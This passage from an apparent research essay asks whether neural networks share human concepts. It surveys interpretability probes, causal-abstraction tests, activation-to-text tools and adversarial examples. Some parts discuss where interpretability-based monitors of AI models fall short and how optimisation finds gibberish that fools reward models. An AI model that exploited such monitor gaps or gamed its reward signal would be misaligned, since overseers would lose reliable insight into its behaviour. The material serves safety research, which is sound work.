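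Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They describe a drop of 10 to 20%, but their detailed results show a drop of at least 10 percentage points in only four of the 18 combinations of concept and probe. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so some of its concepts probably depend on familiar positions. Those concepts would be narrower than the human versions, as with the Othello network trained on tournament games, but not foreign to people.

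### Adding by turning a wheel

The answer is much clearer for small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers can work out nearly everything these networks do. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all such sums. It memorised these quickly, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

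The method it had learned is one that few people would think of. It turns each number a into an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combines two numbers with the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and the matching one for sines, which amounts to turning a wheel by one angle and then by the other. Finally it scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer each cosine is 1.

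One wheel would barely be enough. With k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With the network's five wheels weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is too high by one scores about −2, because only the correct sum scores high on every wheel.

The network almost certainly uses this method. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. But the method uses human concepts, though in an unexpected way. Every part of it is known mathematics, and a student who knows trigonometry can follow it in a few minutes.

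*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work showing that different training settings can produce a second method, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock" method, and that one network can contain both.

Multiplication looked much stranger, because earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies at once, with no apparent pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. When the modulus is 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

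Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent and repeated the analysis. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and four frequencies accounted for most of the structure. The network was apparently converting multiplication into addition, then using the same kind of rotations as the network trained on addition. Nguyen found the same pattern for ten different primes, but in only about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights. Nguyen inferred the method from the structure of the weights and activations, and did not run the removal tests that Nanda and colleagues used for addition.

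This resembles the relabelling of Othello's black and white discs as "mine" and "yours", but is more worrying. Nguyen could interpret the network because mathematicians already had the discrete logarithm. If nobody had thought of it, the neurons would still look like noise. Methods that search for known structure will keep finding human concepts in networks and tend to miss others.

### Was there a rival physics in the orbit network?

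The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues could have used concepts that people lacked. Further training to output gravitational force produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three of the five didn't depend on distance. If these were the network's real laws, its physics would be very different from ours.

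Vafa and colleagues think the network relied on separate shortcuts for different tasks, rather than on a rival ontology, and that these shortcuts failed to generalise. A rival ontology should at least describe the same quantity consistently across similar solar systems, and these formulas don't.

Two later studies explain the failure in different ways. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how the data was encoded. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never fully learned which intervals were close together, so it couldn't measure distance well enough to calculate a force that depends on it. The best linear map from its learned tokens to true positions had an R² of only 0.86,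 and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

Liu and colleagues then gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from growing. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered force with an R² of only about 0.9. With just two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probe recovered force with an R² of about 0.999.

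Newton's laws suggest why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. A network that receives only the last two positions has to supply the acceleration itself, which means working out the force. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse and follow it round, as Kepler did before Newton, and in these experiments that gave better long-range predictions. So the network without Newton's concept had an older human one. The contrast is a matter of precision, since both networks contained fairly good information about both sets of quantities, and the study didn't alter either set to see which the predictions depended on.

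Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, instead suspect that the test was at fault. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on it. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After further training like Vafa's, the network's own output had a correlation of only 0.05. The extra training data contained stars of a single mass, and the training had weakened the network's information about speed and distance. Retraining the whole network can also make a poor one look competent, as it did in a simulation of exploding stars where the original network predicted badly and the probe found nothing.

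The two explanations are compatible. Despite the correlation of 0.91, the probe's readings of the force were wrong by about 25% on average. The original network probably had a rough version of Newton's force, built on a poor map of space, and further training damaged it instead of using it. Whether this is called a concept or a set of shortcuts, it is a less accurate version of a concept people already have.

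### Discoveries in biological models

Biology is a more promising place to look for new concepts, because nobody has a complete list of the right ones. Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's along a curve in a model trained on epigenomic data, which records chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work. The company's researchers also found the tree of life in a model of genomes, with species arranged by their evolutionary relationships.

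The tree of life is a human concept, and finding it in a model of DNA supports the view that the world's structure leads different learners to the same categories. The biomarkers are new, but people already had the concept of a sign of Alzheimer's and evidently understood these once they found them. Goodfire mentions the discovery only in passing and describes no test on new patients. Such a test would be needed to show that the curve tracks the disease rather than a peculiarity of the samples.

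The same problem affects any feature in a biological model that matches no entry in the databases. Suppose a feature in a protein model responds to 200 proteins that no biologist has grouped together. The proteins might share an unknown function, share an ancestor, or come from laboratories that prepare samples in the same way. A failed match is a reason to run an experiment, not proof of a new concept. If the experiment confirms a new concept, people will have learned it, so the confirmed cases will always be concepts that people could learn.

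### New mathematics from AI models

Mathematics avoids some of this difficulty because a proof can establish a result without an experiment. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used ideas from a distant field, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. But the tools were known, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented something fundamentally new. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, they missed the disproof because they had no reason to look for one, rather than because they lacked a concept.

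A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n complex numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), it held that such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. This condition guarantees that the map can be undone near every point, and the question was whether it can then be undone as a whole.

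Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Anyone who knows calculus can understand what the map does, but it is harder to understand why it exists. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but the numbers multiplying them remain unexplained.

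In August, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The results above fit that description. The unit distance proof put known tools to a new use, and the Jacobian counterexample is a new object built only from addition and multiplication.

People can evidently learn at least some of these ideas, though it may take time. Quanta Magazine describes another AI-discovered object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. A computer had checked a version of the statement, but the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said the effort to digest the proof had just begun.

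None of this reveals much about the concepts inside the models. A proof has to be written in terms that people or a proof checker accept, however it was found. For example, anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. One person might have found the factors by trying primes in order, and another by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The answer is the same either way, so you can't tell from it which concepts were used. A model could likewise find a construction using features that no mathematician would recognise, then express the result in ordinary notation because training rewarded it for proofs that pass checking.

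Every term in a formal proof can be traced back to definitions that people supplied, so even a new construction will look like a combination of human concepts once it is written down. People can therefore check the construction and perhaps learn it. But this would be true even if the way the model chose that construction, out of all the useless ones, had no counterpart in human mathematics. An unreadable proof would also be weak evidence of alien concepts, since it might just be long. To find out which concepts a model used, researchers would have to identify them in its activations while it worked, and check whether removing them stopped it from finding the proof.

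## How can a translation of a network's concepts be tested?

Finding a concept in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose one neuron in the vault predictor tracks the diamond's presence perfectly but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the diamond's presence from that neuron with 100% accuracy, even though the neuron has no effect on the predictor's output.

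In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network with this kind of fault and proposed a way to test whether a network uses a concept. The test relies on causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and match each variable to some of the network's activations. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the activations for one variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

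### Swapping a sum

Geiger's team illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. Researchers then run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record whatever it stored for 4 + 5. They repeat the first run, replacing what the network stored for 1 + 2 with what they recorded. If the hypothesis is right, the output is now 9 + 3, or 12.

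One such swap is weaker evidence than it seems. The table shows what the run on 1, 2 and 3 would output if the copied activations held something else.

| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The full total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

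Copying from 4, 7 and 9 can show which two digits the network adds first, but copying from 4, 5 and 6 can't, because each of those digits is larger than its counterpart by the same amount. The hypothesis has to hold for all million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

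The choice of inputs matters just as much in the vault. Copying a supposed "diamond present" variable from a night with an obvious theft into an ordinary night should make the predicted video show an empty vault, but copying a variable for what the camera shows would have the same effect. To tell the two variables apart, researchers need a night on which they know a thief fooled the camera. Copying the diamond variable from that night would still empty the vault in the video, while copying the camera variable would leave the diamond in place.

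Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test right and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older kind of network got 46% right and didn't match the algorithm. So the method doesn't find a match in every network, at least when each of the algorithm's variables has to correspond to a whole block of activations.

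But networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so later versions of the method rotate the activation space and swap values along the new axes. Training finds the rotation that makes the most swaps succeed. This is more realistic, but it means researchers are searching for a map that passes their own test.

### Maps that do the network's work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to almost any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that every layer still distinguishes all the inputs, that some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

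If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. After a swap, the map can also turn the result back into activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The swap then succeeds because the map contains the algorithm, even if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

The team showed that training can find such maps. In their language task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and later breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, every swap produced the right name, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

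Those tests used sentences that were new to the map but contained familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a flexible map failed on the random model. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a map that computes the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, but the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way, as the new names did.

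In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build their reply on this point. They accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, since the map allows people to control it. But they argue that a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who has a general concept of two things being the same should be able to apply it to arrows after learning a task with shapes and faces. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this of a network. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

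Geiger and colleagues also require that a representation can be wrong, which suggests another easy check. When the network makes a mistake that the supposed variable should explain, the variable should have the wrong value. If it has the right value, the network is probably using something else.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, many explanations may pass a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

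There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. The two algorithms always give the same output, but they imply different intermediate results in the network. When both inputs are 1, for example, both conditions in the first algorithm ("at least one" and "both") are true, while both conditions in the second are false.

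| Method | What passed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Find a working part of the network, then interpret it | Parts that compute the function perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| | Consistent readings of the neurons in those parts | 45,543, or about 536 per part |
| Propose an algorithm, then look for it | Ways of matching one of two algorithms to neurons so that every swap succeeds | 159 |

Both proposed algorithms passed. Most of the explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each variable is.

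There are so many explanations partly because the task has only four possible inputs. If a neuron takes a different value on each, there are three places to draw a line between "0" and "1". Six neurons then allow 3⁶, or 729, combinations of lines. Many of these don't fit together as an algorithm, but with so few inputs, plenty do. A richer task should rule out more, and training the network on up to four functions at once did reduce the number of explanations.

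A larger network has the opposite effect. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the number of successful matches from 8 to 3,700. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that did the job perfectly. These results give no reason to expect size to remove the problem, though they don't prove that large language models have it.

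Preferring the simplest explanation would shorten the list, but in these experiments it still left more than one. The correct explanation may also need one more neuron than the simplest, because ordinary training rewards a network for accurate outputs, not for using few neurons. Simplicity is more useful for guarding against maps that contain the answer than for choosing between two short explanations.

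Explanations that pass one kind of test can still give different predictions for others, such as what happens when researchers remove a neuron or train the network further. Unlike the linguist in Quine's "gavagai" example, researchers can run those tests. If the explanations give the same predictions for every change that anyone will make to the network, they are like Quine's rival translations, and the choice between them may not matter.

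### What linear maps leave open

Requiring maps to be linear rules out the most contrived matches. Sutter's team also tried the task with the names on copies of a language model saved at different points in training. The linear map improved roughly as the model did, whereas the most flexible map succeeded from the start. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests it too was supplying part of the answer.

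"Linear" can also mean more than one thing. Yao and colleagues distinguish a probe, which is a direction that reads a property from the activations, from a direction that changes the network's behaviour when added to them. Suppose someone doubles one number in a layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The probe's entry for that number must then be halved to give the same reading, while the other direction's entry must be doubled to have the same effect. This changes the angle between the two directions although the network's function hasn't changed, so a small angle is weak evidence that they represent the same concept.

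Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a linear map can join two unrelated directions into a concept that the network doesn't have. They imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections.

Let this neuron be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let another direction control the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive ones "are", and suppose that both singular subjects are at −0.5. Researchers now swap the value along the diagonal between the two directions, copying it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The activations for the man change as follows, with gender listed before verb:

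(−1, −0.5) → (0, 0.5).

The verb becomes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model makes verbs plural after women, but the gender neuron affects nothing. Swapping along the diagonal turns a difference in gender into a change in the verb.

The team produced this absurd result in a real language model, Pythia 1B. Rotations alone had some effect, but adding just an adjustable linear map on two of the rotated axes made it much stronger. This mistake is easy to catch, because the model's ordinary sentences don't use "are" after "woman". The team's other case is harder, because the model gives the right answers and the proposed concept, the "carry one" in two-digit addition, is sensible. An earlier benchmark had treated it as a plausible variable. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. Copying the carry value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to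 81, and swaps of this kind mostly worked in Llama 3.1 8B.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the two directions that the map had used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly relies on the supposed carry variable. Removal isn't conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but two other results also cast doubt on the variable. The activations for ordinary inputs didn't already lie in the region that produces the corresponding output, as they do for a genuine concept such as whether a subject is plural. The team could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, so researchers who had expected a different rule would have found that one instead.

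This suggests that researchers should check any successful swap by trying the same method on an algorithm that the network almost certainly doesn't use. In the vault example, they could try to make the supposed diamond variable control the weather outside. If that worked as well, the variable's control over the diamond in the video would be poor evidence of a concept.

### New words for a network's concepts

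A translation that passes these tests still has to be put into words, and familiar words can mislead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent new words. OpenAI researchers found a network unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

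Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. New words for two human concepts, the length and diversity of answers, let users control both. Another word, "good_M", stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so people could ask for such answers and study them.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A word like "good_M" might also stand for the wrong concept. If most answers the model rated highly were long, "good_M" could come to mean "long", and the word would seem to work until someone asked for a short answer that was good_M.

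They also argue that larger models won't simply converge on human concepts, because a superhuman system can by definition do things people don't know how to do. That doesn't quite follow, since a chess program can beat everyone by calculating further with familiar concepts. But their practical advice doesn't depend on this argument, because even a slight difference in meaning is a reason to avoid a label that hides it.

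In follow-up experiments later in 2025, Hewitt's team asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They tested the explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words and measuring whether they had the same effect. Some explanations included words that seemed unrelated to the concept but still produced the intended behaviour. A model can therefore respond to an English word in a sense that a human reader wouldn't guess.

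### Turning activations into text

Other tools describe activations directly in ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic's researchers announced Activation Oracles on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their interpretability site. These are language models they trained to answer questions about their own activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need people to supply correct descriptions. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training scores the pair only on the accuracy of this reconstruction, as Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that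 people can read the resulting text directly, whereas they still have to interpret the output of tools such as sparse autoencoders.

An accompanying post with the same title reports that AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and that they could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that the texts contain useful information. But researchers who plant a fault usually choose one they can describe, so finding it doesn't show how the tool would handle a concept with no human name.

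According to Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, tools that turn activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even an imperfect description can justify a closer look at a model, but the absence of any alarming description is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

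The training score should be treated with caution, partly because it depends on how the reconstructor interprets the text, not on how a person would. VGG-16's "animal" dimension, for example, missed some animals and responded to cages. If a language model had a similar concept, the verbalizer could write "animal", and the reconstructor could learn to turn that word back into the network's exact mixture of animals and cages. The reconstruction would be perfect, but a person reading "animal" would wrongly assume that the concept excluded empty cages.

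The text can also leave out something important. If a sign of camera tampering accounts for only 1% of the variation in the activations, a description that never mentions it could still recover the other 99%. The verbalizer might also partly infer its description from context. Given an activation from a story about a burglary, it could write "theft" because a person would expect that, much as ARC's human simulator would.

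To check whether a description is misleading, researchers could give it to people, or to a model that took no part in the training, and ask them to predict which new inputs will produce the activation. The inputs should include difficult cases such as empty cages. Researchers could also reword the description. If the reconstructor succeeds with "animal" but fails with "living creature that isn't a plant", it and the verbalizer may be using "animal" as a private code.

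Researchers could test whether the network uses the concept as described by editing the text, having the reconstructor turn it into a new activation, and putting that into the network. If it does, changing "the diamond is in the vault" to "the diamond is missing" should change the predicted video to match. This is an intervention, like the swaps, so it needs the same removal tests and absurd alternatives. Researchers could also replace the original activation with one reconstructed from the unedited text. If the network's predictions change, the description leaves out something the network uses.

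The most direct test would use a concept that researchers understand but that has no ordinary name, such as the grouping of Othello boards by the next moves they allow. Researchers could train a network to rely on that grouping, confirm this by swapping and removing the relevant activations, and then have the translation tool describe them. A good tool would describe the grouping or indicate that no short description fits. A tool that produced "the same position" would have replaced the network's concept with the nearest human one.

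## If a network has a human concept, can that concept safely serve as a goal?

A perfect translation of a network's concepts would let people read what the network has inferred, but a concept has to be accurate in more situations to serve safely as a goal. An overseer applies "the diamond is in the vault" only to the situations that come up, while a planner with that concept as its goal searches a vast number of possible situations for the ones that score highest. If the concept gives a high score to some situation in which the diamond is gone, a good enough search will find it.

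For a human concept to serve safely as a goal, the network must represent it, and the network's version must still agree with the human one after a search for cases where they differ. The system must also act on the concept, not just use it to predict. For everyday objects, networks often represent something close to the human concept. Research on image classifiers most clearly shows how such a search affects that agreement.

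### From apple to toaster

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. People usually don't notice if each number changes by up to 3% of its range, but such changes can make an ordinary classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. The attacker adapts the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and shifting each number in whichever direction raises the score for "toaster". Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

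Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. Suppose the toaster score is a weighted sum of n numbers, with weights that all have size w but differ in sign. Random shifts of size ε mostly cancel and typically change the score by about εw√n, while shifts that all push the score up change it by εwn. The coordinated change is √n times as large, or about 388 times for this photograph. Over such small changes, a real classifier often behaves roughly like a weighted sum.

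This explains how tiny changes add up, but not why the classifier gives any weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns are useful. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1. They call it robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to the picture x:

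E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for how well it predicts the label, so it doesn't favor a visible tail over a texture people can't see if both predict "dog" equally well.

To test this, the team built training sets that look mislabelled. They chose a new label for each picture, changed the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and then trained a new network on the altered pictures and new labels. The table shows how often these networks gave unaltered photographs their correct labels.

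| How the team chose the training labels | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Subset of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs cats. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so 43.7% means the invisible patterns carry information about what a photograph shows. On this account, a classifier's concept of a cat agrees with ours on nearly all photographs but rests partly on regularities that people can't perceive. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation in purely human terms can't be faithful to such a network.

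Other researchers doubt that this explanation is complete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

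Superposition may also explain these attacks. In the pentagon example, overlapping directions made a picture of a cat and a dog look like a car to the network. An attacker could similarly change many unrelated features slightly, so that their overlaps add up to "toaster". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this in toy models and an image classifier, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition alone was enough to make networks vulnerable in artificial settings. It also found that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute this to both networks learning the same invisible patterns.

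These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on whether the network's concept is alien. If superposition is the cause, the network may have an ordinary concept of a toaster that it detects inaccurately, whereas if Ilyas is right, the concept itself contains something foreign. A planner that used the toaster score as its goal would fail either way, because it could get a high score without a toaster.

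### How much else counts as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far a network's concept extends beyond the human one. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% sure that it showed a cat, and repeated this many times. Then they measured how many directions the resulting pictures varied in. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the measure is

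(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs of one class scored about 10. The pictures that a standard classifier accepted scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and to people they looked like noise. The caption-matching network CLIP did no better. Its pictures for "a photo of a bedroom" varied in about as many directions as its pictures for a meaningless string of letters.

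The method accounts for part of this gap. The search began with random noise and stopped as soon as the classifier was confident, so pictures that needed only a small change kept nearly all the variety of the noise. The figure for the human concept comes only from ordinary photographs, which don't include every picture people would accept as a cat. But the basic finding still holds, because a concept that includes almost any noise image after a slight adjustment can't be the human one.

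Across 18 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better also accepted a narrower range of pictures. Even the best scored about 250 on average, though for a few of their classes, such as horses and deer, the search produced recognisable pictures.

### Attacks that people can recognise

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier's concepts more human by changing how it receives pictures. People see objects at many distances and degrees of blur, and their eyes constantly move slightly. To imitate this, their classifier takes in several versions of a picture at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise and small shifts. It also combines predictions from many of its layers, so an attack has to mislead more than the last few layers.

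When the team searched for image changes that would alter this classifier's label, the changes they found made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the search added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes, and a pear into two apples by drawing an edge through it. Starting from a plain grey square, the search could draw an apple that other classifiers recognised.

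Here the search for errors mostly produced pictures of the new object rather than exposing a flaw in the concept. The result also suggests that human-like concepts depend partly on a network's design. That would fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis and holds that learners share concepts only to the extent that they share data, design and training pressures.

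However, these demonstrations allowed each pixel value to change by up to half its range, 16 times the usual limit. With that much freedom, a search can draw a dinosaur, but small changes that mean nothing to people might work just as well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran stronger attacks within the usual limit. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Some of the changes they found were recognisable and others weren't. An attack that makes sense to people therefore shows only what one search found, and a better search may find one that people can't recognise.

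Resistance to small changes in its input doesn't guarantee that a network has human concepts either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the picture about 86% of the time.

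The average had to be 50%, because every answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers. None of the four stood out, whereas a classifier with human category boundaries would have scored about 86% and pushed the others below 50%. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the team hadn't used to make the pictures, matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. These classifiers agree with people a good deal, but much less than people agree with each other. The gap was widest on pictures aimed at the classifier itself, and a planner would aim at its own concept in the same way.

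But matching the original label on every attacked picture would be the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) classes as invalid 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures that its best classifier got wrong, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or added signs of another. It estimates that people would correctly classify roughly 90% of all the attacked pictures in its test.

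### Optimising a learned idea of a good answer

The concepts of an apple and a toaster are easier cases than anything people would want as a goal for a powerful system. The closest thing to a learned value that developers already optimise is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then used to score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

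In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that would score highly with a reward model ranked first on a standard benchmark. The search produced gibberish that averaged 43.78, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. Each of the 800 gibberish samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random text averaged −3.42, so the reward model usually recognises nonsense, and its concept of a good answer failed only on nonsense that a search had selected.

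A calculation shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose one candidate answer in 10,000 is nonsense with a very high score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will choose nonsense about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates this rises to nearly 10%, and with 50,000 to more than 99%, although the concept is equally accurate in each case.

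An imperfect score doesn't always lead to disaster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same error to every answer's score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so more searching does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour answers that the search can reach. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that language models trained too hard on a reward model often still gave good answers, with quirks such as excessive formatting. These models start out writing ordinary text and may never stray far from it, whereas the search that found gibberish could leave natural language altogether.

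Real quality often improves for a while and then declines as optimisation continues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a second reward model stood in for human judgement. The second model's score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, then fell as those two models diverged further. Developers could stop at the peak, but finding it requires another measure of quality that the optimisation hasn't corrupted.

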